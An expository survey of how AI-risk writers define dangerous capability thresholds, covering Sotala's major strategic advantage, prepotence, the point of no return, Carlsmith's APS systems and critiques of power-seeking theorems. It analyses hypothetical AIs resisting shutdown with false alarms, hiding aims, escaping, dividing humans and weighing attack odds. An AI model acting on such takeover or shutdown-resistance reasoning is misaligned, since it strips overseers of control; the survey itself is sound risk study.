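A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is enough for complete world domination, but an AI could do terrible harm without one. Between 2016 and 2020, several writers proposed less demanding criteria. One of them was Kaj Sotala, a researcher funded by the Foundational Research Institute. His book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) argues that it may be unwise to think only about AIs that could dominate the world. He gives the example of an AI that sets out to destroy human civilisation and succeeds, but is itself destroyed in the attack. Such an AI never dominates the world, so it has no DSA as Bostrom defined it, yet it would be odd to deny that the result is a catastrophe.

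### A separate threshold for each safety problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose story about mail-order proteins Bostrom had borrowed, wrote *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2017) for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The article applies its title phrase to an AI smart enough that people need to start thinking about whichever difficulty they are discussing. An AI can be advanced enough to raise one safety problem and not another, so Yudkowsky sets no single level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous. A longer Arbital article, *Advanced agent properties*, lists the abilities in question and says that "advanced agent" has no neat necessary-and-sufficient definition.

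The main example is an AI that resists being switched off. Suppose a program schedules warehouse robots to ship as many parcels as possible, and an engineer is about to switch it off. For the program to resist, its world model must include the facts that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off-switch, and that fewer parcels will ship if someone presses it. Arbital's term for a world model that includes such facts is "big-picture strategic awareness".

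The program must also use these facts to reason backwards from its goal to an action. To ship more parcels it has to keep running, so it has to keep the engineer away from the switch, and a false fire alarm would clear the room. Arbital calls this "consequentialism", meaning choosing actions for their expected consequences. Here the reasoning has to cross domains, from parcels to electricity to human behaviour.

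Neither ability is enough without the other. A digital encyclopedia could contain every fact about its own hardware without doing anything to protect it. A scheduler could make excellent plans for shelves and robots, but if it planned only for those, its plans would never account for the engineer.

Arbital compares narrow programs to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal can look at the other's work and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. By contrast, an AI that escaped by making its memory chips imitate a mobile-phone signal would have to connect facts about chips, phones, the internet and the people who might notice, which probably requires general intelligence. But an AI might roughly grasp the big picture before it knew anything about phones or network security. It could then have a motive to resist its programmers, and might make a clumsy attempt,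 long before it had much chance of succeeding.

General intelligence is on Arbital's list, mainly as the most obvious way for an AI to acquire the other abilities. Different problems begin at different points:

| Safety problem | What an AI needs before the problem arises |
|---|---|
| It resists a shutdown | Strategic awareness, and reasoning from goals to actions across domains |
| It hides its aims from its programmers | A model of the programmers that predicts they would change or stop it |
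| It finds plans that nobody thought to guard against | Superhuman skill in a field too rich for people to search fully, such as human psychology |
| Several problems arrive at once | Abilities that grow faster than people can respond |
| It gains a decisive technological lead | Enough skill in one kind of engineering, such as protein design that leads to molecular machines |

For an engineer, these thresholds are more useful than a single danger level because they link each safeguard to the ability that makes it necessary. People need a reliable off-switch by the time an AI understands what the switch does, which may be long before it could conquer anything. According to Arbital, a solution may have to exist by the time an AI first acquires the relevant ability, so the safety work has to start earlier.

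The list is less useful for judging how dangerous a particular system is overall. A commenter under the article complained that its author seemed to switch between attributing the hard problems to extremely powerful agents and attributing them to AIs that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The complaint is fair, since a warehouse program that sets off a fire alarm has crossed the off-switch threshold but is only a nuisance. Carlsmith's later criterion avoids this problem by requiring advanced capability as well as strategic awareness.

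### Crucial capabilities

Sotala began from a common criticism of arguments about AI risk, which is that they depend on a long chain of events. The AI has to escape, become powerful and do both without anyone noticing, so a critic who breaks one link seems to have refuted the whole argument. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replies that there are several chains, any of which could end in disaster. He describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage:

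- **Hardware overhang.** Computers become very powerful before anyone knows how to give them general intelligence. The first good algorithm can then run at once as thousands or millions of copies.
- **Speed explosion.** AIs design faster computers, use them to think faster, and design faster computers still.
- **Intelligence explosion.** AIs design cleverer AIs, as Good had imagined.
- **Gradual shift of power.** Companies and governments hand over one task after another because machines do the work more cheaply, until AIs run large parts of society.

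If each route had a 5% chance of occurring and the four were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. The combined figure would probably be lower because the routes are not independent. Strict limits on computer chips, for example, would hinder both a hardware overhang and a speed explosion. Even so, a critic who refuted one route would still have to address the others.

The usual argument holds that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala points out that superintelligence matters here only because people assume it includes the abilities a takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were "dumb" by comparison. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation,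 cyberwarfare and biological warfare, without claiming that these are the only ones. According to the chapter's abstract, he thinks such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

An AI does not need to beat people on every dimension of intelligence to be dangerous. This answers people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions, even if they are right about that. The imaginary hacking system has two of Sotala's three capabilities, if it is good enough at them.

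How capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the world's defences. Suppose an AI helps somebody start an outbreak that begins with 100 cases and doubles every four days. If health authorities take 60 days to detect and contain it, the outbreak doubles 15 times and reaches about 3.3 million cases. If they take 20 days, it doubles five times and reaches 3,200. The AI's skill is the same in both cases, so a score on a test of biological knowledge could not show by itself whether the AI was dangerous. Developers who later measured such abilities, including hacking and self-replication, faced the same difficulty.

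What an AI can do depends partly on what people let it control. Sotala observes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only ordinary human intelligence. The office system could do the same if a government gave it that authority.

### Major strategic advantage

Sotala replaces the DSA with a major strategic advantage (MSA), a level of technology and other strengths sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He uses Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's earlier definition of a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. An AI that destroys humanity and itself has an MSA. So does an AI that kills 50 million people before soldiers shut down its data centres, even though it never comes close to ruling anyone.

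*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* grants that keeping a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as the criterion and preparing for the worst is reasonable in many ways, since people who could cope with an AI capable of world domination could probably cope with a weaker one. But it finds two faults in this strategy. If a DSA turns out to be very unlikely, people may conclude that most work on AI safety was irrelevant. And some defences might prevent an AI from gaining a DSA without preventing it from gaining a major strategic advantage (MSA). For instance, guarded food stores and remote bunkers might ensure that enough people survived an attack to retake control, but they would not prevent the first ten million deaths.

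A catastrophe could also make later ones more likely. After a disaster on this scale, governments would find it harder to cooperate and plan ahead, so they might fail to control the next dangerous AI project. An AI with only an MSA could therefore contribute to human extinction even if it could not cause it directly.

The MSA is also vague, because its definition gives no minimum probability. The threshold of ten million deaths is clear, but an AI meets the definition if its advantages create any risk of them. Almost any AI connected to a hospital network or a power grid poses some tiny risk of a global disaster. Anyone who used the criterion to decide which systems to restrict would have to add a figure, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the AI tried its best to cause one.

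### Why an AI might act before it could win

In Bostrom's scenario, a clever AI behaves well until it has a DSA, as it would if a DSA were the only advantage worth having. Sotala thinks an AI might act much sooner, especially if other AIs exist. If two AIs could each gain a DSA by preparing for long enough, then the longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to strike first, so an attack with poor odds may be better than waiting.

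Suppose, for example, that an AI has a 0.1 chance of success if it attacks today. If it could finish its preparations, its chance would be 0.9, but there is a 0.95 chance that somebody stops it first, perhaps a rival AI or engineers who discover its plans. Success is worth 1 to the AI, and failing or being stopped first is worth 0.

- Attacking now is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- Waiting is worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.045, because there is only a 0.05 chance that the AI gets to make its better attempt.

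The AI does better by attacking now, even though the attack has a 90% chance of failing. With these odds of success, waiting is better unless the AI's chance of being stopped before it can attack later is above 8/9, or about 89%.

The result depends on the assumption that a failed attack and being forestalled are equally bad for the AI. Suppose instead that whoever forestalls the AI lets it keep running and pursuing its goal in a small way, which it values at 0.2, while people still destroy it if it attacks and fails. Waiting is now worth 0.045 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235, more than twice as much as attacking. Waiting would be better than attacking even if the AI valued the peaceful outcome at only 0.06.

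Sotala uses a simple model by Carl Shulman for the more general choice between aggression and cooperation. If P is the probability that aggression succeeds and EU is the expected value of an outcome to the AI, then aggression is rational when

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.1, so an AI that could be sure of a peaceful outcome worth 0.2 would choose peace. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) is fairly hopeful about AIs that might be able to threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning, because their lower chance of success also gives them less motive to start a conflict. He suggests that people could weaken this motive further by credibly committing to make cooperation more rewarding compared with successful aggression.

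How much this would help depends on what the AI wants. An AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as keeping one archive intact, might get 99% of what it wanted from a peaceful arrangement and have almost no reason to fight. An AI that valued every additional processor equally might get a planet full of processors by winning a fight, but only a single data centre by staying peaceful. Peace might then be worth less than a millionth as much to it as victory, and even a very small chance of winning would justify an attack. The AI would also have to believe the offer. If it expected people to delete it however well it behaved, it would have little reason to cooperate.

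Sotala lists other circumstances that would matter:

- An AI that could hide, or that had human allies to protect it, would have less to fear from retaliation.
- An AI that relied on human workers for electricity would endanger itself by starting a pandemic. Automation would reduce this restraint, and so would an ability to build new infrastructure.
- An AI with precise weapons could attack sooner than one that had only indiscriminate ones, because it could spare what it needed.
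- An AI that cared about people now alive would avoid methods that killed them. It might then need more skill to take control.

Irrationality appears in both columns of his table, since it could make an AI attack when it had nothing to gain or hold back when it would gain from attacking.

An AI with an MSA also has options short of all-out war. It might use threats to extort money or computing power, much as a kidnapper can get a ransom without being able to defeat the police. Or it might only want enough independence to defend itself against more powerful AIs. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many flawed prototypes each expect a more capable rival to appear, and rebel while they still have some chance. People eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage. None of these AIs could have won, so none would have counted as dangerous under a test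 for DSA.

The same calculation can also favour people, because attacks with a 10% chance of success usually fail, and everyone would learn from a small failure what such systems might do. But a failed attack could still kill ten million people, and that harm would far outweigh the value of the warning.

### Prepotence

Andrew Critch and David Krueger dropped the assumption that a dangerous AI must be a single agent with a plan. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that is "at least as impactful as humanity and unstoppable to humanity". They explain the two parts as follows:

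- **At least as impactful as humanity.** The effects on the world would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- **Unstoppable to humanity.** No group of humans living at the time could reverse or stop the transformation, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed that it should. Merely changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

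The impact requirement is roughly Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch imagines an AI that sells very cheap solar panels door to door. It covers the world's roofs, ends the need for fossil fuels and changes relations between states. It is transformative but not prepotent, because people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

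On his page about the paper, *ARCHES* (2020), Critch describes prepotence as weaker than human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, but enough to pose a substantial existential risk. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he worked, added in its announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), that prepotence is likely to arrive before superintelligence. Critch and Krueger prefer the concept for two main reasons. First, an AI does not need every skill in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to be a threat. Second, when Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be unstoppable, he seems to assume that it behaves roughly like a rational agent, which they consider an unnecessary assumption. In the interview, Critch adds the practical reason that he does not want people to put off dealing with the risk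 until superintelligence exists.

The paper describes three abilities that might make an AI prepotent. "Technological autonomy" means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research and engineering. Such an AI could expand its industry in ways that people could not resist, as human industry expanded at the expense of other animals. "Replication speed" means copying itself and consuming resources too fast for people to intervene. A virus can destroy a large animal this way without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system. "Social acumen" means persuading nations, suddenly or gradually, to give up control of their resources.

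The virus example supports the claim that prepotence does not require general intelligence. Technological autonomy supports it less well, because an AI that could outdo all the world's best researchers together would be far beyond a well-educated adult in many areas. Not every AGI would be prepotent, since people could turn the office system off at the end of the day. "Weaker" is therefore accurate in the sense that a prepotent AI may have a narrower range of skills, but misleading if it suggests that every AGI is prepotent or that prepotence is easy to achieve. An AI could also have an MSA without being prepotent, for example if it killed 50 million people before soldiers shut it down.

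Prepotence also differs from a DSA because an AI is prepotent only if deploying it *would* transform the Earth. An AI that could conquer the world but never tried would therefore have a DSA without being prepotent. Conversely, a mass of simple machines that copied themselves without any aim could be prepotent, although it would be strange to say that they had a strategic advantage.

Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, so an entire economy can be prepotent. They describe autonomous corporations that take over finance, manufacturing and eventually mining and forestry. If these companies could sustain and expand an economy by trading only with one another, people would have nothing to offer them and so could not influence what the companies did. No single AI in this economy would have to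 be unstoppable, and no single developer would be responsible for the result.

A system can also become prepotent after its release. One company might deploy an AI that lacks some key ability, and the AI might then learn it from software that another company has published. An AI's effects might also become impossible to survive because people have grown weaker, for example after a war that destroyed the resources they needed to control the AI. Even an accurate test of the AI's abilities before release could miss both cases.

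A prepotent AI might be benevolent. Critch imagines one that builds infrastructure everywhere to look after people's health and education. But he and Krueger expect most prepotent AIs to be fatal, because humans need particular temperatures, air pressure, food and water, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. An unstoppable transformation that ignored these needs would probably leave one of them unmet eventually. They compare the result to a planet chosen at random, where people would almost certainly die.

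The comparison treats designs as if engineers chose them at random, which assumes that nobody takes much care. The paper acknowledges this and says that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into making such a system safe. The argument is better as a reason for caution than as an estimate of risk, because if people get the design wrong, they will by definition be unable to undo the transformation.

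### When people could stop an AI but do not

The definition of prepotence assumes that all humans agree on what to do, so it leaves out failures to cooperate. In 2020 Critch said that people would succeed in stopping climate change if they all agreed to stop it, and could probably even give up electricity, though with great difficulty. By this standard, an AI that people could shut down tomorrow if everyone agreed is not prepotent, even if they are evenly split over whether to keep it and it remains in use for a century.

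The difficult case is an AI that causes the failure to cooperate. In an example that Critch counts as prepotent, the AI wins public office, arranges deals between nations and embeds itself in their plans. Whenever people try to organise against it, it divides them again with threats or offers. Everybody wants it to stop, but nobody can hold a coalition together for long enough.

That judgement fits the definition if agreeing on an aim is different from being able to act on it. Prisoners may all want to escape but be unable to if the guards can listen to every conversation and bribe anyone who hears of a plan. Similarly, people who all want to stop an AI may be unable to if the AI can break up every attempt. If they fail only because of their own quarrels, they have the ability but are not using it. In practice the two cases would be hard to tell apart, because an AI trying to divide people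 would exploit their existing quarrels.

People might also be able to survive a transformation they cannot stop. Critch and Krueger call an AI "extinctive" if it leads to extinction even though humanity could have prevented this at every point but "somehow fails to exercise this ability, right to the very end". They say this may be very important but set it aside, partly because they expect prepotent AI to be unsurvivable by default. The omission is significant because a government deciding what to do about an AI needs to know whether people *will* stop it, and the definition covers only whether they could.

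### The point of no return

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could lead to a decisive strategic advantage. In 2020 he argued that the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose their ability to influence the outcome, is more important than the day AIs visibly take control, which people tend to treat as the date of a takeover. He argued that the point of no return could come well before any visible takeover, just as a chess player can be in a hopeless position 20 moves before checkmate.

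In a hypothetical case, a government hands its tax collection, power grid and police dispatch to AI systems in year 1, and by year 4 it has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work. From then on, it cannot switch the systems off without a collapse that no minister would accept, although a historian might date the takeover to year 9, when the systems first ignore an order. If a safer replacement takes three years to develop, work on it has to begin in year 1, when nothing seems to be wrong.

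Sotala describes another way to lose control without a confrontation. An AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by rejecting it. The AI is then in charge although it is still confined. He also lists reasons people might deliberately free an AI, including competition, crime, desperation, ethical beliefs and confidence that it is safe. The AI does not have to overpower anyone in these cases, so a test of whether it could win a fight might come back negative until after people had decided to defer to it or free it.

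Critch and Krueger's definition of an "unsurvivable" AI uses a similar date. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch says that an AI technology has become unsurvivable in 2085 if humans are doomed from that year on, whenever they actually die. His date comes only when humanity as a whole can no longer save itself, while Kokotajlo's can come sooner because it depends on the small part of humanity trying to reduce the risk. For example, persuasive AIs might make public debate so bad that nobody could win support for restrictions. Those AIs would not be prepotent, because everyone acting together could still shut them down, but it would already be too late for the people who saw the danger to prevent it.

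Nobody could observe such a date directly. Influence usually declines gradually, so the date also depends on how much influence counts as enough. People might also believe they had passed it when they were only discouraged.

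## 2021: Carlsmith's advanced, planning, strategically aware systems

Critch and Krueger had dropped the assumption that a dangerous AI must be an agent with a plan. Carlsmith made planning part of his definition a year later, in April 2021, because *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* addresses a narrower question. It estimates how likely AI systems are to seek power in ways their designers did not intend and permanently disempower humanity. He needed a category of systems that would have reasons to seek power and whose attempts to gain it would be worrying, so he chose systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (APS systems).

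### What each property is for

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A collection of smaller systems also counts if together they automate the tasks almost completely. The condition excludes systems whose attempts to gain power would not matter much. For example, it excludes a program that beats every human at Go, because skill at Go brings little power.

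This is a lower bar than Bostrom set for the superpowers of technology research and economic productivity, which require a system to outdo the rest of civilisation. An APS system could outperform the best individual workers by a wide margin and still lose to large organisations with good technology, including AI.

A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. One of Carlsmith's examples is a person who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then does it. The person knows roughly what each cut would cause and chooses one with good consequences, such as the tree missing the house. An AI qualifies if treating it as a planner predicts its behavior well, even if nothing inside it looks like this procedure. Its objectives need not be simple or long-term, and it need not plan all the time. Carlsmith prefers the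 word "planning" because people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm but would rarely say that it is planning to do so.

A language model can write an excellent business plan on request without choosing its words to bring about anything in the world, so producing a plan is not enough to make a system a planning system in Carlsmith's sense.

A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. It should be able to predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could. Carlsmith notes that this is close to Yudkowsky's "big-picture strategic awareness".

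Planning and strategic awareness make the argument from instrumental convergence apply to a system. Suppose an AI manages an investment fund, and its objective is flawed because it covers only the fund's *reported* value. Control of the accounting software would let it report any value. Predicting that it will try to take control of the software requires knowing that it is planning to raise the reported value and that its model of the world includes the fact that controlling the software would help. Advanced capability doesn't affect this prediction, only how far the attempt might get.

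Carlsmith says he tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions, and he lists this among the places where his argument is most likely to mislead. It would be a mistake to classify a system as a planner because it writes out numbered steps before it acts, and then expect it to notice every route to power. The prediction depends on a stricter sense of "planning" than the classification does.

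The table shows how he applied the two conditions to systems that existed in 2021.

| System | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | Yes | No, because its models cover only the Go board |
| MuZero, which learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves | Yes | No separate verdict, but its models covered only games |
| Self-driving cars | Yes for some, as far as he understood them | Probably not, because they rely on maps and short-term predictions of traffic |
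| GPT-3, a language model | Unclear, because its output does not settle the matter | Only if it used a broad model of the world to make plans |

Carlsmith was also unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carried out complex strategies over long periods, but he could not tell whether it represented their distant consequences or had just learned what tends to work. These judgments do not cover the far more capable agents of 2026.

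### Why the category includes harmless systems

None of the three conditions requires a wide range of skills, although strategic awareness requires a broad model of the world. The hacking system imagined at the start is an APS system if it plans and understands how gaining power would help its calculation, even though it fails school geometry. The office system is not an APS system, because it is only as good as a competent person. Having no goals of its own would not exclude it, since Carlsmith counts systems that plan only after somebody gives them a task.

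An APS system therefore need not be a human-level AI, an AGI or a superintelligence. Of the more precise thresholds, Carlsmith prefers human-level AI defined in terms of automation, but he thinks the threats he describes could arise before machines reach it. A drawback of his weaker standard is that it includes some systems that threaten no one.

One such system might be better than any human at designing cancer drugs and understand what power could do for it, but be very bad at hacking, persuasion, investment and military strategy. Carlsmith considers such a specialist much less dangerous than a system with broad abilities. A system might also seek power by a method it is bad at, like a brilliant hacker who tries to gain influence through journalism but is a poor journalist. Other systems will have objectives that never give them a reason to seek power in unintended ways.

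A system doesn't strictly have to be in this category to be dangerous either. Carlsmith concedes that systems outside it might seek power in unintended ways, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument about APS systems has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table shows the product of the probabilities up to that row.

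| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
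| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 2 uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, Carlsmith says there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to burn. Similarly, developers might build APS systems because those are the cheapest systems to produce with their methods. Training on large amounts of internet text, for example, makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. But Carlsmith expects incentives to build APS systems mainly because planners are useful for work such as running a company or a series of experiments. The remaining 20% mainly reflects the possibility that specialised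 systems without these properties can do such work just as well.

Two problems with training support premise 3. Training usually rewards a proxy for what the designers want, and a system may find a way to satisfy only the proxy. An AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A system can also do well in training for the wrong reason. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, an AI may learn to look for green arrows, and in a new maze it will go to the arrow instead of the exit. Carlsmith still gives the premise a probability of only 40%, because he expects testing to expose many such faults and expects liability and regulation to discourage risky releases. An AI could hide its faults until release, but only if it cared enough about being deployed and nobody caught it.

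The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects "warning shots" before damage on that scale, such as weaker systems lying to people or trying to escape from test environments. These warnings might not lead to a real solution, because developers who penalise an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only detectable lies. More capable systems would also be better at judging when they would be caught, so the warnings could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained.

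Carlsmith introduces the ability to disempower humanity only at premise 5. A system can meet his definition of an APS system, seek power, contribute to a trillion dollars of damage and still lose. He gives humanity a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment in that situation. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage (DSA), by contrast, is something its holder has before any conflict starts. Carlsmith's argument also does not require a single winner. Chimpanzees are powerless even though no one person or institution rules the world, and people could end up in a similar position among many competing AIs, so his argument does not assume a fast takeoff.

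Whether premise 5 holds depends on the opposition as well as on the AIs. An AI that hacks has to beat the defences of its time, which other AIs may be running. If it wants more chips than it can buy or steal, it needs factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. But its copies might coordinate better than human groups do, biological weapons would not harm it, and an AI spread across unknown computers would offer no clear target for retaliation. Carlsmith thinks a frightening incident might lead to strict worldwide limits, and he notes that people have already held back from human cloning. But he also notes that climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. His 40% is a judgement about all these considerations rather than the output of a model.

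The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that do not fit every premise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%, but he did not specify which premises had changed. Raising premise 3 alone from 40% to 80% would bring the product above 10%.

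Splitting an argument into more premises can also make its overall probability too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who gives 90% to each premise gets 53% from six premises but only 28% from twelve, even if the twelve are just the original six each split in two. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

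### Power as a number of options

The case for premises 3 and 4 relies on the claim that power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent that can reach more outcomes is more likely to be able to reach one it likes. For a formal version he cites Alexander Turner and colleagues. The basic idea is to ask how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. In the simplest case, where the agent makes one choice among final outcomes, it can be written as

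power(s) = E[max v(o)], taken over the outcomes o that the agent can reach from s.

Here v(o) is the value that a goal assigns to outcome o, "max" picks the best outcome within reach, and E is the average over goals.

Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off or stay on. If it is off, the only outcome is that it does nothing. If it stays on, it can sort an archive, play chess or design a canal. Each goal gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1, and the power of a state is the average value of the best outcome the AI can reach from it. Being off therefore has a power of 1/2, and staying on has a power of 3/4. With n reachable outcomes, the power is n/(n + 1).

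All four outcomes are equally likely to be the AI's favourite, so it prefers to stay on for three quarters of the goals. Swapping the value of being off with the value of sorting the archive turns any goal that favours being off into one that favours staying on. The same swap works with chess and with the canal, so every goal that favours being off has three rearranged versions that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem uses rearrangements of this general kind.

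An agent can have many options and still be unable to beat an opponent. A chess player may have 30 legal moves and lose after every one of them, while the other player needs only one move that gives checkmate. The formula covers only one agent, so it cannot represent how one agent's gain affects another. If a new communications network gave people and AIs a thousand new options each, both would have more power by this measure, but neither would have disempowered the other. *Power seeking* describes the question of which notion of power the argument needs as under-explored. The question matters because premise 5 requires a notion on which one side can lose, which this formula does not provide.

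The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems fall well short of what the argument for catastrophe requires. He separates three claims:

- Certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

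Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can therefore find power useful without pursuing it, and can pursue some power without wanting to rule the world. According to Thorstad, the theorems mostly support the weaker claims, and some concern only keeping options open or avoiding shutdown.

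The off-switch example has the same limitation. It shows that most random goals favour staying on, but not what the AI would do to stay on. Extra options also add less power as their number grows. An AI that went from 99 possible outcomes to 9,999 would raise its power by less than 0.01, which might be too little to justify starting a war.

Thorstad also objects that developers do not choose goals at random. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about the designers can show that choosing a goal takes some judgement, but not that people who use their judgement will probably fail. This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as forecasts. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's argument, because he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and discusses the difficulty of controlling objectives separately.

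In 2021 Carlsmith had considered a similar doubt, that most people do not seem very hungry for power. He replied that few people will devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People's restraint may therefore reflect how hard power is to get. Thorstad's example suggests otherwise, since he would not rob the bank even if it were easy. Whether an AI would seek power depends on how much is available, what the AI would have to do to get it, and what else it cares about.

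### The 2025 restatement

Carlsmith took up these questions in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, an essay from February 2025. He writes that people too often move from "power would be useful to this AI" to "this AI will seek power", and that his own 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of it. He replaces that step with three groups of conditions for "going rogue", meaning seeking power in problematic and unintended ways.

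- **Agency.** The AI can plan, and planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand. It is consistent enough to carry out a plan it has chosen, and the plans it considers include one for going rogue.
- **Motivation.** The AI cares at least partly about what happens in the world, over a period long enough for it to gain power and use it. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task within ten minutes may have no time to benefit from stolen computers.
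- **Incentives.** Going rogue is the AI's best option overall, once it has taken into account everything it cares about.

Advanced capability is no longer a separate condition. It now matters because it affects an AI's options and chances of success, which also depend on the AI's surroundings.

Carlsmith gives most attention to incentives. He imagines an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on what he calls her ambition (how much she wants the money), inhibition (how much she dislikes lying and stealing), failure aversion (how bad it would be to fail) and satisfaction (how happy she is in her job). This framework resembles Shulman's formula for aggression and cooperation, but Carlsmith separates how much one values having power from how much one dislikes what one must do to get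 it.

Suppose that a rich life in hiding is worth 100 to her, lying and stealing −30, failure −80 and keeping her job 10. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 80 = −5, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 60%. If lying and stealing were worth −90 to her instead of −30, she would not steal even if she were certain to succeed.

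Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to make an AI safer. "Motivation control" shapes what the AI wants, and "option control" shapes what it can do. Societies use both against theft, since parents teach children that stealing is wrong and shops lock their doors. Neither measure has to work perfectly if the two together make honest behaviour the better choice.

If an AI has an overwhelming advantage, most of these considerations stop mattering. Carlsmith describes a condition slightly stronger than Bostrom's DSA, in which a superintelligence could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. It would not need to worry about failure, and it could choose a route that its inhibitions did not cover. If it had an aversion to lying, for instance, it could mislead people with true statements. Even a slight preference for having control would then be enough to motivate a takeover. In *A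 framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the essay, he recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make one paperclip and takes over the world to be sure it has succeeded. The plan would be much less attractive if it carried even a 1% risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip.

A commenter on the earlier version argued that an AI might decline to take over even if it easily could. It could sell its work and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips with the money, whereas a violent takeover would mean a costly war and make enemies of other AIs. The commenter expected future wars to be between mixed coalitions of people and AIs. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI able to take over would try to. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because AIs that lawfully gained nearly all the world's wealth could also leave people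 with little influence, and the commenter acknowledged that the argument did not cover a peaceful transfer of control.

Carlsmith thinks AI agents will probably meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because a good assistant has to carry out long tasks and produce results in the world. In his view, the agents of early 2025 already met many of these conditions. He is much less sure about the incentive condition, even for superintelligent agents. The first superintelligence would probably appear in a world full of slightly weaker AIs, some of which would be guarding it, so it might not have a decisive strategic advantage.

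He therefore introduces a broader idea, the "global vulnerability condition", in which humanity's continued control depends on AIs choosing not to seek power, on people successfully restricting what AIs can do, or on some combination of the two. A DSA held by one AI is an extreme case. The condition also covers situations in which takeover has only a substantial chance of success or would take several AIs.

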